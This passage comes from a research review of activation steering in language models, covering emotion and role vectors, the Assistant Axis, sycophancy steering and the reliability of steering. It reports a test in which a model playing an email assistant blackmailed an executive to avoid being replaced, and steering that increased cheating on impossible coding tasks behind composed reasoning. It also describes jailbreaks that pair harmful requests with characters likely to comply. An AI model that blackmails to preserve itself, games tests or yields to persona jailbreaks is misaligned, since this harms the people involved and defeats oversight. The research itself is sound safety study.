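| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The paper's abstract highlights 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These figures measure how much ratings of each emotion depended on which emotion the researchers had steered toward, not the effect of increasing the coefficient. The strength column doesn't isolate that effect either, because it averages texts steered toward disgust with texts steered toward joy, where disgust falls. The interaction is more informative because it measures whether the effect of strength depends on the target. Disgust and fear also rank first on this measure, and surprise ranks last.

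A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure with surprise, since the dataset had 5,839 comments labelled as surprise and only 814 labelled as fear. Raters disagreed about how much surprise a text contained. The reliability of ten people's average rating was 0.28 for surprise, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, above which the text generally became harder to understand. At that strength, steering toward disgust barely reduced comprehensibility (from 5.83 to 5.70), but it raised perceived disgust only from 0.75 to 1.98. At full strength, comprehensibility fell to 2.77. Fear offered a better trade-off. At 0.30, texts scored 4.50 for fear and 4.90 for comprehensibility, so using a single recommended strength for all emotions makes some much weaker than they need to be.

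In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the steering settings all recognised the shifts toward joy and anger. The text stayed fluent when steered toward joy but became garbled profanity when steered toward anger.

### What people noticed and the classifier missed

The classifier's scores mostly rose and fell with the human ratings. Across the eight steering strengths, the correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. The abstract describes their average, 0.776, as agreement on text quality, but according to the results section, it comes from emotion ratings. Each correlation uses only eight averages, and two sets of scores that both rise with steering strength will correlate even if they differ on individual texts.

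People perceived mixtures of emotions that the classifier mostly did not detect. They rated texts steered strongly toward anger almost as high for disgust (2.68) as for anger. Steering toward disgust raised their anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30, and steering toward fear also made texts seem sadder. Steering usually raised the classifier's score for the target emotion and left its other scores the same or lower. With anger, however, the classifier mostly labelled the texts as disgust, which the human ratings suggest was partly right.

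A classifier may make an emotion vector look more specific than it is. The classifier's accuracy on a standard test was only 66%. Individual human raters were not very reliable either, with single-rater reliability between 0.24 and 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, so a study of emotional tone needs several raters for each text.

### Can steering change tone without changing judgement?

Tone seems easier to steer than judgement. Almost any reply can sound cheerful or afraid, but to become less sycophantic and still agree when the user is right, a model must distinguish true claims from false ones. The results from Izawa and colleagues only partly support this. Passionate language was the easiest trait to produce, but Qwen was easier to steer toward hallucination than toward humour, and the resigned tone of the loser trait was hard to produce.

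Changing tone alone is also hard. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts staying the same, but their published examples change the facts too. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about a father in an office job and a family that watches sitcoms and plays board games. With a vector steering it toward anger, it wrote about parents who can't afford new clothes or a washing machine.

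Emotion vectors can also change a model's choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words from short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities while steering it on the words describing one activity in each pair. A "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. With a gain of 212 points, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

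The same vectors affected serious misbehaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of these scenarios. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that a "desperate" vector raised this rate and a "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate steering toward anger also increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

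In programming tasks with impossible requirements, adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating by similar amounts. Subtracting calm produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding desperation sometimes left the model's written reasoning composed and methodical, so a person rating its tone might have noticed nothing wrong.

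## Role vectors and the default assistant character

A role such as judge or pirate combines many traits, so a single vector for the role might change all of them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected activations for 275 roles to find where a model's default character, the helpful assistant, lies among them. One main direction separated the assistant from most other characters, and preventing models' activations from shifting along it made the models harder to persuade into harmful behaviour. Another group then used the vectors for individual roles to reduce sycophancy, and the roles' names only partly predicted the results.

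### Collecting the characters

Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The roles ranged from editor and gamer to ghost, oracle and hive, and each role had five system prompts. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, including one about how it views people who take credit for others' work. The default assistant also answered them, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

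A judge discarded answers that ignored the role and sorted the rest by whether the model fully played the role or still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over each group. The role vector is a role's average minus the default assistant's average.

They then ran principal component analysis on the averages for the roles. The main direction of variation ordered the roles almost identically in all three models (correlations above 0.92), with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and bohemians at the other. The default assistant was very close to the evaluators' end on this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

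They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference in means:

axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

At the middle layer, the direction defined this way had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction in every model. The paper recommends this definition because the main direction might not concern the assistant at all. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the main direction didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

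The main direction also depends on the list of roles, which contains many fantastical characters. If the list contained only occupations, the role vectors might vary most along a different direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that features which push a model into storytelling also move it along a similar assistant-to-roleplay direction, so the axis may partly separate the assistant from fiction in general.

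A model can also leave the assistant's character by playing the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* reports that the vectors for most assistant-like traits, including accommodating and cooperative, point away from its vector for the user's role, though only modestly.

### An older character underneath

A base model is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's answers to the base version of Gemma, the main directions were nearly the same as in the chat version, and the first had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Some of this agreement arises because both versions processed the same text.

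Steering gives better evidence that the assistant draws on characters the model learned before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. When the openings were about the speaker's traits, the completions described more agreeable traits. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters in the training text, with the idea of being an AI added later.

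### Moving a model along the axis

The researchers tested the axis by assigning chat models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as economist or debugger, and asking questions like "Where did you come from?" Without steering, Qwen usually said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant, it said as an economist that it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger that it was Alex Carter, with over ten years' experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role.

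Steering toward the assistant made it harder to jailbreak the models, that is, to trick them into answering requests they would normally refuse. The test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a character likely to comply with it. Without steering, these combinations produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. Steering significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, mostly without making the models refuse outright. For example, when asked to answer as an eco-extremist how to disrupt businesses, the unsteered Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

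Distance from the assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. In another test, Qwen first played one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the second. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers when playing demons.

### Drifting out of character

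Models can also leave the assistant character without anyone assigning them a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code and mostly did when helping with writing, but they moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the researchers' term for this movement, persona drift, suggests a gradual change. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model in its assistant character, while emotional disclosures and demands that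 it reflect on its own nature moved it away. A conversation may therefore seem to drift because the user's messages become more intense.

None of these were frontier models, and all the users were simulated. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 frontier models from ten organisations and measures drift in their behaviour rather than their activations. It found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, although coding had kept the smaller models stable over 15 turns. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a single anchor to restore the assistant's manner largely undid it.

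### Holding a model in range

A constant push toward the assistant could damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues set a minimum position instead. They call this activation capping. If v is the axis, rescaled to length one, and τ is the minimum, each activation h becomes

h' = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

If τ is 4, an activation at 1 on the axis gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation to 4. An activation at 6 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and doesn't move. Unlike the target method for honesty, capping barely moves an activation just below the minimum.

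The researchers tried several minimums and ranges of layers. The best minimum was close to the default assistant's average position, and they applied it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

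They chose these settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. A 60% reduction from the original rates would still leave more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working.

Capping also helped in several long conversations. One simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The unsteered Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, an isolated user hinted at suicide. The unsteered Llama endorsed leaving the world behind, while the capped model recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers replayed the same user messages to the capped and unsteered models, so these cases don't show how a user would respond to the better answers.

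The minimum also needs recalibrating for other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt Qwen3 32B's axis in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant fell below the English minimum, so capping at that minimum would change even its ordinary replies.

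The English axis still steered the model well in other languages. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant character in nine languages, the rate of harmful answers was only 2.1 percentage points higher with each language's own axis than with the English one.

### Skeptics, judges and devil's advocates

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether the publicly available role vectors could reduce sycophancy. They chose three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three agreeable ones (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector by contrastive activation addition from about 2,000 labelled questions. They rescaled every vector to length one and added it at a middle layer of Gemma 2 27B or Qwen3 32B.

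The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question appeared with the answers in both orders, because Gemma strongly favoured option A. The main measure was

log P(answer matching the user's opinion) − log P(other answer)

At a value of 3, the matching answer is about 20 times as probable as the other. Without steering, Gemma averaged 1.01 and preferred the matching answer 59.7% of the time, while Qwen averaged 3.00 and preferred it 84% of the time. The table shows how much steering changed the average and the preference rate, with changes in the rate given in percentage points.

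| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, rate | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On the log ratio, the three critical roles averaged 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. By the rates in the table, the figures are about 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Judge vector shows why the measures differ on Qwen, since it made the model much less confident in the sycophantic answer but seldom changed which answer it preferred. The 98% figure therefore overstates how closely these roles matched the purpose-built vector in changing Qwen's answers.

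The role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. On Gemma, the critical-role vectors pointed, if anything, slightly toward sycophancy, yet steering with them reduced it. The role vectors are therefore not weaker copies of the sycophancy vector. Both kinds of steering could still produce the same change in later layers, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* does not claim that they work by different mechanisms.

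### Was it the role?

On Qwen, part of the reduction may be unrelated to roles, because random vectors of the same strength also lowered the log ratio, by 0.76 on average (standard deviation 0.91). The critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average, and the purpose-built vector did no better when compared with random vectors at its own setting. Random vectors had less effect on the rate, so the drops of 18.1 points for Skeptic and 16.6 for Devil's Advocate are more convincing than the Judge's 4.4. On Gemma, random vectors hardly changed the log ratio, and the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

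Agreeable roles did not reliably make either model more sycophantic. On Gemma, they barely changed the log ratio (−0.05, +0.05 and +0.10). Qwen was a poor test because it already agreed 84% of the time. The Pacifist vector also made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth", and the settings chosen for the other two vectors steered it away from their roles.

Gemma became less sycophantic when steered toward two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, while Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. Steering Qwen away from Contrarian lowered the log ratio by 2.27, as much as steering it toward Devil's Advocate. Steering Qwen toward Contrarian may also have reduced sycophancy, because the researchers kept only the setting that reduced it most relative to random vectors.

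The Assistant Axis lowered Qwen's log ratio by 2.41, more than any single role vector did. If the researchers kept the axis's original sign, it pushed Qwen toward the default assistant, whereas every role vector points away from that default. Pushes in broadly opposite directions would then have had the same effect, which again suggests that Qwen's answers on this test are easy to disturb.

The shared starting point also explains why roles with different stances can have similar vectors. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the first is the role's departure from the default assistant and the second is how critical its stance is. A sceptic could be (2, 1) and a peacekeeper (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6 despite their opposite stances. Subtracting the average of the two roles instead of the default leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Kelkar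 and colleagues chose not to isolate the stance this way because they wanted to move the model away from its sycophantic default.

In Gemma, the real Judge and Peacekeeper vectors had a similarity of 0.65, and Judge was closer to Peacekeeper than to either of the other critical roles. But Judge lowered the log ratio by 0.56 and Peacekeeper by only 0.05. Leaving the default character therefore can't explain the effect on Gemma, and something particular to the critical roles must have contributed.

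### Sixteen facts

A vector that reduces agreement may also make a model reject true statements, as Buchan's did. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. All 16 replies contained the correct fact under each of the Skeptic, Judge and purpose-built vectors, as they did without steering. Under the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 replies contained it and the other three were unclear.

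An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* said that the role vectors, unlike the purpose-built one, kept the model accurate when the user was right. The current version omits this claim. The original keyword scoring gave the purpose-built vector 9 out of 16, compared with 14 for Judge and 13 for Skeptic, but it counted a reply that explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. The difference disappeared when an AI reviewer later regraded the saved replies.

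The new check is still weak evidence of safety. A model that got 17% of such claims wrong would score 16 out of 16 about one time in 20. The reviewer knew which vector had produced each reply, and more than two thirds of the saved replies had reached the storage limit and may have been cut off. The check also tested for the correct fact rather than for agreement with the user, so a reply could pass after needlessly objecting to a user who was right. Buchan's two-sided test would be stricter.

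### Agreeable characters set by a prompt

Models prompted to play agreeable characters tend to be more sycophantic than models prompted to play disagreeable ones. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) had each of 13 open models play 275 characters, ranging from a monk who prays for the suffering to a financier who strips companies of their assets. Each model filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire as every character. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?" Full agreement scored 1, partial agreement 0.5 and disagreement 0.

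Agreeableness correlated positively with sycophancy in nine of the 13 models, most strongly in Llama 3.1 8B (0.87). In gpt-oss-20b, the largest model tested, the correlation was negative (−0.48). The abstract gives the largest effect size as 2.33, but the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28.

The two studies use different comparisons, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the agreeable role vectors' lack of effect. Shah and colleagues compared characters with each other, while Kelkar and colleagues compared each role with the default assistant. In the same nine models, the average character was less sycophantic than the model with no character. Llama scored 0.36 by default, 0.09 with the more agreeable half of the characters and 0.01 with the less agreeable half. Agreeable characters can therefore be more sycophantic than disagreeable ones but less sycophantic than the default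 assistant. In that case, one wouldn't expect steering toward an agreeable role to raise sycophancy above its starting level.

The prompt study also has a weakness, because it counts every agreement as sycophancy. A monk who rejects a user's plan for revenge may simply disagree with it. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect the characters' opinions rather than their willingness to defer.

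### Does a role's name predict what its vector does?

A vector can represent a role reliably and still fail to make the model play it. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) built vectors for six occupational roles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models answer the same questions in every role, then subtracted the default assistant's activation on each question so that the question's subject would largely cancel out. When they repeatedly rebuilt the vectors from new answers, every vector was closest to others for the same role, and even a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law remained distinguishable.

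On Qwen, steering raised the share of coherent answers fully in the intended role by up to 22.8 percentage points. On Llama, whose vectors had passed the same checks, the gain was at most 7.0 points. A role prompt did at least as well as steering on Qwen and about 20 points better on Llama. Combining the prompt with a weak vector added another 5.0 to 7.8 points where the answers stayed coherent, but it did not slow the role's decline over a 30-turn conversation.

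The way researchers collect examples affects the resulting role vector too. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 occupations from requests that someone in each job might make. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with the chemist vector and asked what a diamond symbol represents, it described a small molecule or functional group. A vector built this way may push the model toward chemistry topics without making it reason like a chemist.

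A role's name is therefore a reasonable first guide to what its vector does, but the vector still has to be tested. The name predicted the effect of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge on Gemma fairly well, but not the effect of the agreeable roles, or which way to steer Qwen along Scientist and Contrarian. Part of the difficulty is that the name describes a character, while the vector represents a change from the default assistant, whose habits differ between models. Comparing sycophancy in one model when the same roles are set by prompt and by vector would show how often the two methods agree.

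## Reliability and side effects across attributes

The experiments described so far used different models, judges and benchmarks, so we can't compare their scores to tell whether, for example, humour is easier to steer than honesty. A few studies have tested many behaviours with the same procedure. They found that some kinds of behaviour responded far better to steering than others, and that even vectors that worked on average shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on a sizeable share of inputs.

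### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that didn't, paired every prompt with 20 questions, and took the difference in mean activations at layer 15 between the two sets. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

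The table compares steering with a prompt that only told the same model who or what it was. The paper gives no corresponding averages for format.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. Llama evidently has the knowledge, since it played the public figures well when prompted. Steering may fall short because the vector is added only at layer 15, whereas a name in the prompt affects every layer, including the early ones that retrieve facts about the person. The researchers used layer 15 for all 50 behaviours, so steering earlier might narrow the gap with prompting.

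The ranking in the table is also uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper produced a different one. That experiment tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and stock characters and format reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Public figures ranked last in both experiments, so that finding is the most reliable.

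Results also varied widely among behaviours of the same kind. Steering toward hallucination scored over 60 points higher than prompting for it, but steering Llama toward psychopathy did worse than prompting. Misaligned behaviours as a group gained only two points. A large gain can also mean that the prompt was weak. Developers train models to be accurate, so a model may not follow an instruction to hallucinate.

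Steering damaged relevance and coherence much more than prompting did. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all the trials, which may include coefficients well above the best ones, so they may overstate the loss at a sensible setting. Still, a judge can find a trait in text that makes little sense, as the humour experiments showed, so a personality score of 90.8 doesn't mean the answers were good.

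### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Take a question with two possible answers, and let m(x) be the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Steering changes this by

Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m(x)

The input x is anti-steerable if Δm(x) is negative, and the anti-steerable fraction is the share of inputs for which this happens.

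Suppose that steering changes m by these amounts on ten inputs:

2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1.5

The average change is +0.5, but the anti-steerable fraction is 30%. If the model originally gave the target answer a 60% probability on the last input, steering cut it to 25%. A vector that moved every input by 0.5 would have the same average and an anti-steerable fraction of zero. The fraction depends only on the direction of each change, so a shift of −0.01 counts as much as one of −1.5. Random vectors would average about 50%, because a random direction is as likely to help as to hurt.

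Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report this variation input by input. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of two-option questions. The questions covered many personality traits as well as sycophancy, truthfulness and attitudes relevant to AI risk. For each input, they tried seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the values of m. They classed an input as anti-steerable if the slope was negative. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

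The answer format caused part of this variation between inputs. Suppose a vector shifts answers toward the target behaviour by 0.5 but also toward the letter B by 1. It then moves an input by +1.5 when the target answer is B and by −0.5 when it is A. If A and B are the target answer equally often, the average is still +0.5, but half the inputs move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found such biases even though they had balanced the letters in the training data. The favoured letter differed between datasets, and on Yes/No questions the models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but little in others.

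In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured the anti-steerable fraction on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way. The fraction ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so for the worst behaviours the vector was no better than a random one at moving inputs in the right direction.

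Braun also tried to fix the problem by adding instructions, solved examples or both to the training prompts. The seven kinds of prompt produced different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well and still moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

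The same thing happens in longer written answers. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a Stanford professor's endorsement of a wrong option. They steered the models to mention the hint in the reasoning they wrote before answering. They then counted the answers that began to mention the hint and those that stopped:

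change in rate = (answers that started − answers that stopped) / all answers

In several cases, steering improved many answers but worsened nearly as many, so it had almost no net effect. Reporting only the improved answers would have made these vectors look successful. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU questions, it raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89%, and reduced the share that followed the hint without mentioning it from 31% to 5%. Accuracy on the same questions fell by seven percentage points.

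A count of the answers that stop mentioning the hint under steering still includes some noise with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A tiny disturbance early in an answer can change everything after it, so some answers would probably stop mentioning the hint under any intervention. Repeating the count with random vectors would show how many of the changes are due to the steering direction.

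Sorting inputs by a relevant property can be more informative than a single count. For example, Buchan's two-sided test of sycophancy separated users who were right from users who were wrong.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun found two measurements of the training data that predict how well a steering vector will work. The first is how closely the contrast pairs' differences align in direction. If two pairs have differences of (1, 4) and (1, −4), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with it. If both differences were (1, 0), the vector would be the same, but the similarity would be 1.

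The same problem is visible in the length of the vector. In the example, each difference is about four times as long as the average vector. The typical ratio was about two in Braun's most steerable datasets and above four in the least steerable.

The second measurement is how well the vector separates the positive and negative examples. It projects every activation onto the line between the two means and calculates

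d' = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

When the means are 2 apart, d' is 2 if both variances are 1, but 0.5 if both are 16, in which case the two groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d' had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. This suggests that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well, but the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model. The measurements also rank behaviours without identifying which inputs a vector will steer the wrong way.

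Across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, the separation between positive and negative examples was unrelated to the trait score under steering (a correlation of −0.045). This conflicts less with the d' result than it seems to. Bas and Novak used the plain difference, which doesn't account for the spread within each group as d' does. They also correlated it with the final trait score instead of the gain from steering, and a trait can score highly without any steering. They describe the measure inconsistently, referring to activations in one place and trait scores in another.

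*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested whether crowding, meaning how close a sparse autoencoder feature's direction lies to those of other features, predicts the feature's steerability. At two layers of a two-billion-parameter model, the correlation between crowding and steerability was only 0.19 to 0.29 in absolute value, though it was stronger in a nine-billion-parameter model. How often features were active together did not reliably predict steerability.

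*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified prompts on which steering had failed to produce the target word. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts, the prompt's activation lay on the negative side of the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. That may be too strong, since steering is meant to move such activations, and some of these prompts may only have needed stronger steering. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where small disturbances had large and erratic effects on later layers, and stronger steering seems less likely to help in those cases.

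More training data helps, but how much depends on the method and the model. For most of Braun's datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Bas and Novak report that for a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied with larger coefficients before quality collapsed. In SteerScope, a comparison of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues built vectors from five different sets of 24 examples each. On the smaller of their two Gemma models, the average gain from a plain difference in means was 0.027 on a two-point scale, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.039 between example sets.

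### How well the effect survives a changed prompt

Developers can't build a new vector for every prompt, so vectors need to transfer between prompts. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), although the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

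Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That may hold for short multiple-choice answers in these two models, but in the experiments with misleading hints, one set of questions produced a large effect in one model and none in another.

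Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, designed a stricter test. They compared four steering methods on six models and eight behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They chose each method's strength once, on separate data, and kept it fixed. A method then had to meet three requirements:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, accuracy on the target must rise by at least five points, and the effect must not vary much between inputs.
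- **Ability:** average accuracy on general tests must not fall by more than two points.
- **Robustness:** the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its original level under every changed prompt.

The researchers published full verdicts on refusal for two methods in four models, and none of the eight combinations met the first requirement. Some came fairly close. For example, contrastive activation addition raised the probability of refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.65 to 0.77, which is above 0.70, but the gain was only 0.12. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so the size of the gains is more informative than the fact that none passed.

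The effect on general ability depended heavily on the method. In Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition changed accuracy by at most one point on four tests. A vector from principal component analysis lowered accuracy by 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on MMLU. A method the researchers call inference-time intervention lowered it by about ten and five points respectively, but they added its vector to the residual stream, whereas the original method steers selected attention heads. They also chose each steering strength only for how well it controlled the target behavior, so a weaker setting might have done less harm.

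The changed prompts gave the model a role, labelled the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The first two had mixed effects. A role prompt, for example, raised the steered refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86 in Llama 2 13B Chat but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 in Qwen2.5 7B. Base64 lowered every refusal score, as the table shows for contrastive activation addition.

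| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

These drops may occur because these small, fairly old models can't read Base64, which is a simpler explanation than Ding and colleagues' view that steering is brittle. All four scores are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Only Gemma met the robustness requirement, because its steered score was already low and had less far to fall to the level of guessing. The measure also ignores how the unsteered model scores on the changed prompts, so a vector that did nothing could retain 100%. The role and relabelling tests are therefore better evidence about steering, and they show moderate losses in some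 models and none in others.

The reliability of steering can depend more on the task than on the prompt. For instance, the creativity vector built from word lists did not reliably improve results on open-ended tasks.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, became a common standard for comparing steering with its alternatives. It tests activation steering, prompting and finetuning on 500 concepts. One of its results is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. But as Yang and colleagues point out, AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. Some newer steering methods score higher on AxBench than a good prompt does.

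SteerScope keeps these scores and adds nine other measures of side effects, covering knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, strict instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, susceptibility to jailbreaks and needless refusals. The table shows how much steering changes Gemma 2 9B's AxBench score relative to the unsteered model. This score is the harmonic mean of the three component scores and ranges from 0 to 2.

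| Method | Concept, gain | Relevance, loss | Fluency, loss | Combined gain, English | Combined gain, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Prompt written by a model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| LoRA (light finetuning) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
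| Full finetuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
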